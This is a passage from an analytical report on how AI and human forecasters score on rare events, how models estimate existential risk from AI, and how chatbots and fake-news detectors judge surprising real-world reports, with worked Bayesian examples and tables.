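Good Judgment's other complaint, that models copy market prices, has more support. The version of ForecastBench that Cassi competes on gives entrants a recent market price with each market question. Bastani and colleagues had already found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Of its 122 forecasts, 26 matched the price exactly, and half were within half a percentage point of it. A half-point error matters little at 40%, but it can turn 0.5% into 1%.

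Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used 423,396 forecasts to test how much entrants improved on the market price they were shown. Of 527 entrants, 442 did clearly worse than if they had simply submitted that price. None did clearly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters did convincingly better, with squared errors 0.022 and 0.017 lower than the market's on the day forecasts were due. Dominus argues that the uncorrected test is fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand.

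The Forecasting Research Institute also runs its own models with and without the market price. On the leaderboard's scale, they typically score 51.5 without it, hardly better than always answering 50%. With it they score 68.1, while submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9. These models have no search tools, so the figures understate what a system like Cassi's can do without the price. Still, much of a good score on market questions can come from other people's forecasts. Nobody trades contracts on whether a particular dam will fail, so a model asked about one has no market price to use.

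People sometimes beat the market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the market over 16 races. But those races were all in one national election, so they are far from independent, and the disagreements Good Judgment highlights were about close contests, such as Iowa, where the two forecasts were 52% and 43%.

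### What the scores show about a 2% event

ForecastBench includes many outcomes that are unlikely according to market prices. Dominus found that half of its market questions are priced within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. An event priced at 98% counts too, because it would be unlikely not to happen.

The table shows how four forecasts would score against the market and Metaculus's professionals if both put an event at 2%. Lower scores are better on ForecastBench, and higher scores are better on Metaculus.

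| Forecast | ForecastBench, no event | ForecastBench, event | Metaculus, no event | Metaculus, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.0004 | +0.038 | +1.9 | −300 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | +0.002 | −0.058 | −3.1 | +92 |
| 20% | +0.040 | −0.320 | −20 | +230 |

A forecaster who knows that an event's true chance is 0.1% gains an average of only 0.00036 over the market on ForecastBench, one-sixtieth of Cassi's lead. Overestimates are much easier to detect, because a forecaster who gives 20% to events with a 2% chance loses about 0.032 per question. A good score on ForecastBench is therefore reasonable evidence that a system does not wildly exaggerate the chances of unlikely events, but almost no evidence of whether it can rank them by likelihood.

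Metaculus's log score is more sensitive. When an event has a 0.1% chance, a forecaster who says 0.1% scores an average of 1.6 points more than one who says 2%. If a fifth of the questions were like this, that knowledge would raise the bots' overall score by about 0.3 points. In spring 2026, Metaculus's 95% interval for the gap between the teams extended 3.6 points in each direction, which is too wide to detect an advantage of that size. A single surprise could also decide the result. The teams shared 99 questions that season. If the bots had said 0.1% and the professionals 2% about one event that happened, the bots' average score per question would have dropped by 3 points relative to the professionals', more than the professionals' entire lead of 1.25 points.

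Human forecasters have met the same difficulty. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* describes a set of questions on which its author beat the crowd on most of the low-probability ones, but did badly on one question with an intermediate probability, which accounted for most of the difference in scores.

### The missing calibration figures

A direct test would collect the events that AI forecasters put at around 1% and count how many happened. There seems to be no published count of this kind for the systems that now rival superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives rankings and p-values, and Metaculus's spring results give scores. Metaculus also says that 67% of its yes-or-no questions that season resolved "No", but this doesn't show how many were long shots. Only 63 of the 99 shared questions were yes-or-no. Even if all 63 had been about unlikely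 events and none had happened, the rule of three would have excluded only true rates above about 5%.

ForecastBench has enough data for a better test. The largest sets of resolved market questions contain about 3,000 questions, roughly half of which had a price near 0% or 100%. If those 1,500 questions were independent, they would be enough to test forecasts of 1%, but not 0.1%.

However, some of those questions would be poor tests. According to Lightning Rod's *Foresight 32B Beats Frontier LLMs on Live Polymarket Predictions*, most questions on Polymarket have prices very close to 0% or 100%, often because the outcome is already settled in practice. The company, which builds forecasting models, therefore used only questions priced between 5% and 95%. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can add information beyond the market price, but it removes nearly every unlikely event. A better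 selection would keep unlikely events that are still undecided.

The indirect evidence does not settle whether models overestimate or underestimate the probability of rare events. Dominus's results are weak evidence that the average entrant overestimates it. Compared with the market, entrants did worst when the price was near 0% or 100% and best when it was near 50%, and the difference in squared error was 0.035. When the price is 2%, a forecast can be at most two points below it, so a large error relative to the market must come from forecasting too high. If the 2% price is right, a forecast of about 21% would have an expected squared error 0.035 higher than the market's. However, the average includes weak and outdated models, and the difference was only 0.013 among the 90 strongest entrants.

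Other evidence suggests that models give probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, cite an earlier test on 300 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, in which leading models were systematically overconfident. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability and are sometimes too confident, but thinks they are now close to matching the best human forecasters. De Neufville works with a company that makes an AI forecaster.

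Instructions also affect the direction. Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, which should lower the bots' estimates for sudden changes. The makers of other bots disagree about whether to push forecasts closer to 0% and 100% after the model produces them. If a bot's tail probabilities depend on such choices, a finding about one bot may not apply to another that uses the same model.

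Giving a model the market price does not clearly improve its forecasts of very likely or very unlikely events. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) had models predict whether particular words would come up in companies' earnings calls. The models were better calibrated when asked to treat the market price as a starting point to evaluate, particularly for events whose price implied a probability in the middle of the range.

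Human crowds have a longer forecasting record than language models. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four platforms. Crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some areas with serious consequences. People who are well calibrated on average may therefore still be poorly calibrated on the subjects where a rare event would matter most.

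### A 5% forecast that came true

In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar reward. The event happened, and in November AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) noted that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, had announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

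Compare these forecasters with someone who had said 50%. The likelihood ratio in that person's favour is

$$\frac{0.50}{0.05} = 10$$

Anyone who had trusted the two forecasters equally on this subject should now favour the one who said 50% by ten to one. On Metaculus's scale, the 50% forecast would have scored 230 points more than the 5% forecast.

But this forecast attracted attention because it was wrong. Forecasters give 5% to many events, and a forecaster who is perfectly calibrated will see one in 20 of them happen. Suppose one forecaster gave 5% to each of $n$ independent events, another gave 50% to each, and we hear only that at least one happened. The likelihood ratio is then

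$$\frac{1 - 0.5^n}{1 - 0.95^n}$$

| Number of events | Chance that at least one happens, if 5% is right | Likelihood ratio in favour of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10 |
| 5 | 23% | 4.3 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 92% | 1.1 |

If the Millennium Prize forecast was the most striking miss among 20 forecasts, the evidence shrinks from 10:1 to about 3:2. The full record would be far more informative. If exactly one of the 20 events happened, the record would favour the forecaster who said 5% by about 20,000:1.

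Alexander argues that this miss is part of a pattern, because top forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Repeated misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to selection than a single miss. But they may share a cause, such as an assumption that AI would advance slowly, in which case a dozen misses would be only slightly better evidence than one. Alexander also notes that some experts deny there is a problem.

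The example partly fits the view that all forecasters fail on rare events, since both people and AI systems missed this one. But AI forecasters often read human forecasts, so the two misses may not be independent. At 5%, the event was also only borderline unlikely by this report's standard, so the miss is weak evidence about forecasts of 0.1%.

Success in forecasting a very likely event provides even less evidence of skill. Good Judgment describes a test by the *Financial Times* on American interest rate decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while an AI system at one point put it below 90%. Rates were cut, but the likelihood ratio between forecasts of 100% and 90% is only about 1.1. If rates had not been cut, the superforecasters' log score would have been minus infinity.

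### Skill depends on the subject

Li and colleagues asked four Claude models and two older Qwen models 3,000 questions from Polymarket. The models could not search for information or see prices. On the later half of the questions, the Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. A forecaster who gave the events' overall frequency as the probability for every question would have scored 0.216. That score implies a frequency of about 32% or 68%, so the typical question did not concern an unlikely event.

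Scores differed more between subjects than between Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sport, where lower is better. But these scores depend on how rare the events were as well as on skill. If only 10% of the weather events happened, a constant forecast of 10% would score 0.09 and beat the model. Skill on a subject also did not carry over reliably to a newer version. On 34 questions about geopolitics, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. The newer models may even have had an advantage. The test counted questions resolved from the end of June 2025 as new to all the models, but Li and colleagues list a training cutoff of August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6.

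Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested older models on 25 questions in each of six subjects. GPT-5 answered 84% correctly in geopolitics and 52% in sport. For unlikely events, accuracy of this kind is almost worthless, because someone who always answers "No" to 2% events will be right 98% of the time. The study's Brier scores would be a better guide, but some of them look wrong. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right and had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, the worst possible score would have been

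$$0.88 \times 0.25 + 0.12 \times 1 = 0.34$$

The scoring may have treated confidence in "No" as a probability of "Yes".

The study's examples of models reading the news are more useful. One question was whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model answered "No" with 85% confidence. After reading headlines saying this was likely, it answered "Yes" with 65% confidence, but the tariffs did not rise that far. If the first answer meant a 15% chance, the headlines multiplied the model's odds by about ten. Searching the news can bring reporting bias back into a forecast. The effect of news varied by subject. Ten news extracts per question raised GPT-4.1's accuracy in finance from 40% to 68% but lowered DeepSeek-R1's in entertainment from 68% to 40%.

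### Questions that begin with "if"

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as how likely a dam is to fail in a strong earthquake. Estimates of small probabilities often depend on conditional estimates. If a strong earthquake has a 1% chance and the dam would then have a 10% chance of failing, the chance of an earthquake that makes the dam fail is 0.1%.

Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems did not seem to fully understand the questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander expect gradual improvement but think current systems are still worse at these questions than top superforecasters. The institute is working on a new test. Until it publishes one, a system's ability to match human forecasters on ordinary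 questions is only weak evidence that the small probabilities it calculates from conditional steps are reliable.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to check when the condition is unlikely. If each condition has a 5% chance, about 19 out of 20 questions can't be scored, so getting 300 scored forecasts would take about 6,000 questions.

Many people who ask a conditional question want to know about cause and effect. For example, engineers lower a reservoir when they find something wrong with its dam, so dams with lowered reservoirs may fail more often than others, even though lowering the water makes each of them safer. A forecaster's correct answer to the conditional question could therefore mislead someone deciding whether to lower the water.

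The Forecasting Research Institute is studying these questions with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and play on to see what that decision caused. They can also replay the same position many times and count the outcomes. An event with a 0.1% chance would occur about ten times in ten thousand replays, which is enough to check a forecast that no ordinary tournament could test. But the game has fixed rules and a complete record of every position, so a system that forecasts its rare events well might still forecast dam failures or wars poorly.

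## What models say about disasters that have never happened

Human extinction has never happened, so there is no frequency to learn from. Researchers can't replay human history to count extinctions, as they can replay a strategy game ten thousand times to count rare events. Nobody would be left to score a forecast of extinction that came true, either. Researchers can still test whether people and models give stable answers about extinction, study why they agree or disagree, and check whether their answers follow from others that are easier to test.

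### One question, 241 models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The wording came from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question. Each model gave a probability between 0 and 1, to any number of decimal places, and a 90% confidence interval. The models had no web access. Kauk averaged five answers from each model.

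| | Models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

Averaging explains only a little of the models' agreement. Kauk's figures for variation between runs imply that single answers have a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, which is still only a quarter of the researchers'.

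More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. By Kauk's calculation, a typical model's estimate would be 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens and 13.2% at $16. Newer models' estimates were neither higher nor lower than older models', but they varied less. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points for later ones. More reasoning barely changed the estimates. It mainly raised the top of the 90% range, which was 2.7 points higher at maximum effort than at medium effort. Reasoning can reveal more ways an estimate could be wrong, but it doesn't provide new data about extinction.

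Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by post-training, and are probably not independent judgements. The survey question and its published results may have been in the training text, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk does not rule out that more capable models have some information about their own abilities, which could explain why expensive models gave higher estimates. But those models may just have retained more of what people have published. One way to find out would be to train a model on text without any published estimates and see whether it still gives 10%.

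### Why the agreement is weak evidence

If 241 people have read the same engineer's report on a dam, their agreement reveals little more than the report does. The same is true of models that learned from much of the same text. Suppose that $\theta$ is the best estimate the evidence allows, in log-odds, and that model $i$ gives the answer

$$x_i = \theta + c + e_i$$

where $c$ is an error that all the models share and $e_i$ is an error of its own. Averaging many models removes most of the separate errors but none of the shared one. The spread of the answers reveals only the size of the separate errors. The models could therefore cluster tightly around 10% whether the best estimate was 10% or 0.1%.

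The formula for questions that share a cause also works for forecasters whose errors are correlated. With the correlation of 0.77 that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found between three older models, 241 models are worth

$$\frac{241}{1 + 240 \times 0.77} \approx 1.3$$

independent ones. That correlation comes from ordinary forecasting questions and may not apply to this one. But even with a correlation of 0.2, which is more typical of people, the 241 models would be worth only about five.

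For the same reason, the closer agreement among newer models does not show that they are accurate. Kauk notes that they may agree because they share more training data or similar post-training methods. Someone who asks several chatbots and gets about 10% from each could easily conclude that experts agree on the figure, but the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

### How far apart the human forecasters are

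In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The largest gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was on AI.

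The organisers paid participants for persuasive arguments, but few changed their minds. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist who led the project says that the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between the two groups more than halved in percentage points but shrank by less than a fifth in log-odds.

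Neither group is clearly right. The Forecasting Research Institute later found them about equally accurate overall on 38 short-term questions, although both had underestimated AI progress. The experts were also not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on such risks.

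Some of the disagreement is about timing. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to debate the subject. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. For a question covering the next 1,000 years and a broader set of bad outcomes, such as AI causing the loss of half the world's population, 80,000 Hours gives the figures as 40% and 30%. Kauk's question set no deadline and included disempowerment as well as extinction. The models' 10% is therefore not directly comparable with the tournament's forecasts for 2100, and a model could give a much lower figure for extinction by that date without contradicting itself.

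### From 5% to one in 15 million

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In a follow-up, they asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" after showing them ten known probabilities, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

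| Group | Extinction from any cause by 2100 (median) | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Public, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, odds with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The new format lowered the public's median estimate of the probability of extinction by a factor of 750,000. By comparison, superforecasters and experts differed by a factor of six.

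The lower figures may not be closer to what people believe. When the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list. But the original percentages may be no better, because people who want to express a very small chance often don't know which number to use. Karger recalls an interview with Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who claimed to be an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

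Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes a related problem that researchers have known about for decades. People usually treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but they overestimate its probability when asked to think about it. Morris calls this a "Heisenberg effect" because asking the question changes the answer. If so, a survey about extinction can't measure how much weight people normally give the risk.

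At the time of the interview, Karger's team had not tried the new format on superforecasters or experts. No published study seems to have tested it on language models either. The closest is *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which asked three OpenAI models whether one business model was better than another. Each model answered 20 times in each of three formats: yes or no, a five-point scale, and a probability from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-mini almost always said "No" in the first format but leaned towards "Yes" in the other two, while o4-mini was fairly consistent. The study shows that the format can change a model's answer, but it did not involve small probabilities.

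A better test would ask the same models for the probability of extinction as a percentage and as odds, each with and without examples. This would separate the effects of format and examples, which the public survey changed together. Kauk's question, which asked for a number between 0 and 1 and gave no examples, was closest to the percentage version without examples. If models rely on how people write, asking for odds should lower their answers even without examples, because people often use phrases such as "one in a million" for lightning strikes and lottery wins. Interpreting the results would not require knowing the true risk, because a model that answers 3% in one format and 1 in 30 million in another is incoherent.

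### Building an estimate from parts

Another approach is to break a disaster down into steps and estimate the probability of each. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability that AI causes human extinction, often called p(doom), into four components. According to the paper, nobody appears to have collected expert estimates of these components.

Breaking a risk estimate into steps shows where people disagree. Two people who put a risk at 5% and 0.1% may disagree about only one step, and there may be evidence about that step even though there is none about the disaster as a whole.

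The drawback of breaking down a problem is that errors multiply, as with the dam's three floodgates. If a disaster requires six steps and every estimate is 1.5 times too high, the result will be 1.5<sup>6</sup>, or about 11, times too high. If the errors are the same size but independent, and as likely to be too low as too high, they partly cancel, and the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. Breaking down a problem is therefore much safer when the errors in the parts have different causes, which is unlikely if one model estimates every part.

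A disaster may also have several possible causes, whose probabilities have to be added. People can find this hard even when they have all the numbers. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, discuss earlier experiments in which people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probability of every path to it. When Ingendahl and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that a small group who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect.

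Any list of causes will also leave out those that nobody has thought of, which is the missing mass problem again. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic risks from AI. They propose that one team regularly write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. The American government already does something similar for terrorism, and has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Detail makes the damage easier to estimate but the scenario less likely, since a bomb at that corner is much less probable than a bomb somewhere in the country. Adding up the scenarios gives only a lower limit on the total risk, even if every estimate is right.

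### Panels of simulated experts

Breaking down a risk can require hundreds of estimates, and human experts are slow and expensive. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tried using language models instead. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts separately give estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary of the group's views, and revise their answers. In their version, one model plays five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and also writes the summary.

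Nobody knows the answers to the questions that matter most, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on similar questions with known answers. They used three sets of cybersecurity tasks that AI agents had attempted. They gave each panel the results of all but one agent, and the panel estimated the missing success rate. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for the average of the other agents. The panels did much worse when the names of the agents and tasks were hidden, so their estimates relied on prior information about those agents and tasks. They were worse at estimating their own uncertainty, and their plausible ranges contained the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks.

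Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies of human experts. In one, experts had estimated how likely an attacker was to succeed in developing malware with a language model's help. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by an average of 5 points, while the two human panels were 17 points apart. The models differed more from people on questions without a natural upper limit. For example, starting from a figure of 10 groups, the panel and the models estimated how many would carry out ransomware attacks if they had a very capable model. The human panel's median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Claude Opus 4.1's was 175.

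The clearest case of **anchoring**, in which an estimate stays close to an available number, came from a question about ransom payments. The instructions said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question was meant to cover only victims who pay, but its wording was ambiguous. In each panel, four of the five simulated experts started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz made the wording clear, every first estimate for the least capable model was within 6% of $550,000. If a larger calculation multiplied the $165,000 by the 30% payment rate again, the expected loss would be less than a third of what it should be.

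Discussion made this error worse. One of Claude's simulated experts had understood the question as intended and answered $575,000. After reading in the summary that one estimate was much higher than the rest, that expert lowered its answer to $275,000. The tests with known answers couldn't have revealed this problem, because they used a single round of estimates with no discussion.

Giving a model different roles also does little to make its errors independent. On the ransomware questions, different experts played by the same model were 2.4 points apart in the first round, while the same expert played by different models was 4.8 points apart. After discussion, the gap between experts fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, rather than by how closely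 a panel agrees at the end. Different models may also share errors, as they did in Kauk's study.

The tests with known answers also provide little evidence about unlikely events. In one set, four of the ten agents found none of the 40 software flaws. By the rule of three, their true success rates could still be as high as about 7%. A panel that predicted 5% and one that predicted 0.1% could therefore both seem accurate, although using one figure instead of the other would change a risk estimate by a factor of 50.

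## How models treat surprising reports

Nobody would be left to report human extinction, but most other unlikely events have witnesses. People often ask a model whether a startling report is true, and a claim that was very improbable beforehand can be well supported once somebody has reported it. The odds form of Bayes' rule, which earlier turned a positive medical test into a probability, also works for testimony. If $H$ is the event and $R$ is a report of it,

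$$\frac{P(H \mid R)}{P(\text{not } H \mid R)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(R \mid \text{not } H)}$$

### When to believe an improbable claim

Suppose an event has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, and a newspaper would report it 95% of the time if it happened. How believable the report is then depends on how likely the newspaper would be to print the story if the event had not happened.

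| Chance of this report if the event did not happen | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the event happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 95,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,500 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 0.9% |

As a rough rule, a reported event probably happened only if a false report of it would be rarer than the event itself.

The false-report rate applies to this particular story, and it can be far lower than the share of a newspaper's stories that contain mistakes. Suppose a newspaper misprints the winning lottery numbers in one issue out of 1,000. Any given combination had a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of winning, yet readers can be 99.9% sure that the printed one is correct, because a misprint could have produced any of millions of other combinations. A stranger who claims to hold the winning ticket deserves much less trust, because anyone lying about winning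 would make that same claim.

Further reports help if they are independent. With two independent sources that would each invent the story once in 100 cases, the probability rises from 0.9% to 47%, and a third raises it to 99%. Three websites that copy one article count as one source. This is a problem for chatbots that search the web. The *Miami Herald* columnist Oppenheimer reports a researcher's warning that Russia and Iran have created hundreds of fake news sites and that chatbots increasingly rely on them.

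Finding no report is also evidence. If a search would find a report with probability $s$ when the event happened, and would find nothing when it didn't, the likelihood ratio of an empty search is $1 - s$. The values of $s$ below are illustrative.

| Claim, 50% likely before the search | $s$ | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A large asteroid has hit the Moon | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| A builder has had a freak accident in a small town | 30% | 41% |
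| Something happened after the searched records end | 0% | 50% |

### Real events that models call fake

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos*, built a detector from two checkers that both use GPT-4o, by now an old model. One checker examines the video's content, the other also searches the web, and a small trained program combines their verdicts. One of the errors they analyse involves a genuine video about a man who fell at a building site and was impaled on a steel rod. The content checker called this "a highly improbable scenario", although it had been instructed not to reject a video for implausibility alone.

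A freak accident is extremely unlikely to happen to any particular builder on any particular day. But there are millions of builders, and people post videos of freak accidents rather than uneventful shifts. The relevant prior is therefore the share of freak-accident videos that are genuine, which may be quite high.

The search-based checker tried three queries, found no matching news and also judged the video fake. Luo and colleagues object that the accident may have happened in a region with little English-language reporting, or that local outlets may have used different words to describe it. The same reasoning worked well on a video claiming that an asteroid had struck the Moon, because news outlets worldwide would have reported that. The checker seems to have given the lack of coverage the same weight in both cases.

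The table adds up the verdicts that Luo and colleagues report for their two collections of test videos.

| Checker | Real videos called fake, FakeSV | Fake videos called fake, FakeSV | Real videos called fake, FakeTT | Fake videos called fake, FakeTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | 14 of 238 | 153 of 304 | 72 of 200 | 54 of 99 |
| With search | 95 of 238 | 217 of 304 | 101 of 200 | 85 of 99 |
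| Combined | 54 of 238 | 280 of 304 | 22 of 200 | 81 of 99 |

The checker with search caught more fakes, but it also rejected 40% of the real videos in one collection and half in the other. Its "fake" verdict therefore multiplies the odds that a video is fake by only about 1.7 or 1.8. The combined system's verdict multiplies them by about 4 or 7. But if 1% of the videos in someone's feed were fake, only about 4% to 7% of the videos it flagged would actually be fake. This problem doesn't show up in the test collections because a third to a half or more of their videos are fake.

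Some models also distrust certain categories of true stories more than others. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested four models, without search, on 1,421 real articles about celebrities and 379 real articles on subjects such as politics and crime. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of the celebrity articles and 7.4% of the others fake. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely called either kind fake.

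If celebrity stories are false more often than political ones, a model is right to give them a lower prior and demand stronger evidence. But DeepSeek did not separate fake celebrity stories from true ones very well. It recognised only 51% of a separate set of fake celebrity articles, so its verdict of "fake" multiplied the odds that an article was fake by about three. The low error rates of Claude and Gemini on true articles don't prove good judgement either, since a model that called every article real would never reject a true one.

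Writing style does not seem to be the main cause. When Lai had 50 celebrity articles rewritten as hard news, GPT-5.2 called 32% of them fake, up from 22%. In 35 of the 85 errors Lai examined, the model treated claims about private life as impossible to verify. This resembles the mistake about the building site, because a true story about a couple's separation may not be publicly confirmed.

### Events after the training data ends

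A model's **knowledge cutoff** is the date its training text ends. Without search, the model has no record of a later event whether or not it happened, so the missing record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way.

Some chatbots have denied surprising reports that were true. On 3 January 2026, hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about the raid. It used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as the search service Perplexity, according to a *Wired* passage quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini got it right.

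ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff was September 2024, more than a year earlier. That explains why it had no information about the raid, but not why it stated confidently that there had been none. Two days later, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked it the same question, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. Their CJR article, *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), argues that the underlying model is unlikely to have changed in two days, so the fault lay in the decision whether to search.

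The question itself was a reason to search. Suppose the chance of such a capture since the cutoff was 1 in 1,000, and people are 1,000 times as likely to ask why it happened if it did happen. The question alone then raises the probability to about 50%, before anyone checks a source. But according to CJR, a Perplexity spokesperson said that the system had flagged *Wired*'s question as "likely fraud" and therefore devoted less computing power to the answer. If outlandish questions are more likely to trigger such a flag, the system will tend to spend less computing power on the reports that most need checking.

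Models have also disputed the date. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 before its release, with its internet access off. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had training data only through 2024 and accused Karpathy of trickery when he said it was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that it repeatedly dismissed his attempts to prove the date. The model accepted the date after it went online.

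The model should have treated 2025 as the most likely year even before Karpathy said it was. Companies spend months testing a model after collecting its training text, and people then use it for months or years, so a model whose data end in 2024 will have nearly all its conversations in 2025 or later.

People share these anecdotes because they are strange, so they don't show how often such errors occur. But they suggest that telling a model the date is less effective than letting it search. In *Time craziness from the past*, a user of Google's developer forum describes sending Gemini 2.5 a screenshot of a phone showing a March 2025 date, which the model called "hypothetical". No published experiment seems to vary the stated date and measure how a model's probabilities change.

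A related experiment shows how weak a model's judgement can be without knowledge or search. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini played various American adults and rated 40 true and 240 false claims about events after its cutoff, from 1 (least believable) to 7. On average, it rated the true claims only 0.77 points higher than the false ones, and only 0.28 points higher than the false claims about which it reported no factual knowledge.

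Guo and colleagues then gave the model a description of common persuasion techniques, such as appeals to fear, and a note that using one doesn't make a claim false. On claims the model had no information about, this widened the gap between its ratings of true and false claims from 0.28 to 1.66 points. Without the note, the description made Gemini 2.5 Flash rate true claims as less believable and did not lower its ratings of false ones. The improvement from using both may not carry over to other falsehoods, because GPT-4o wrote all the false claims in the test.

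### How far search helps

Search usually works for news that large outlets cover. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. The best three answered 94% to 96% correctly. Chatbots that found the right article almost always answered correctly, and over 70% of errors came from finding nothing relevant or relying on a different article. This helps explain why search corrected the denial of Maduro's capture, which was widely covered, but made Luo and colleagues' checker too suspicious of reports like the building-site accident, which received less coverage.

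Search is less effective when the question contains a false detail. The Stanford researchers changed one fact in each question, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Four leading models that had scored 88% to 96% on the original questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. Some models identified the false detail and still gave a wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, pointed out 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. It may have answered as if the false detail were true, or it may have detected the error but failed to find the right fact.

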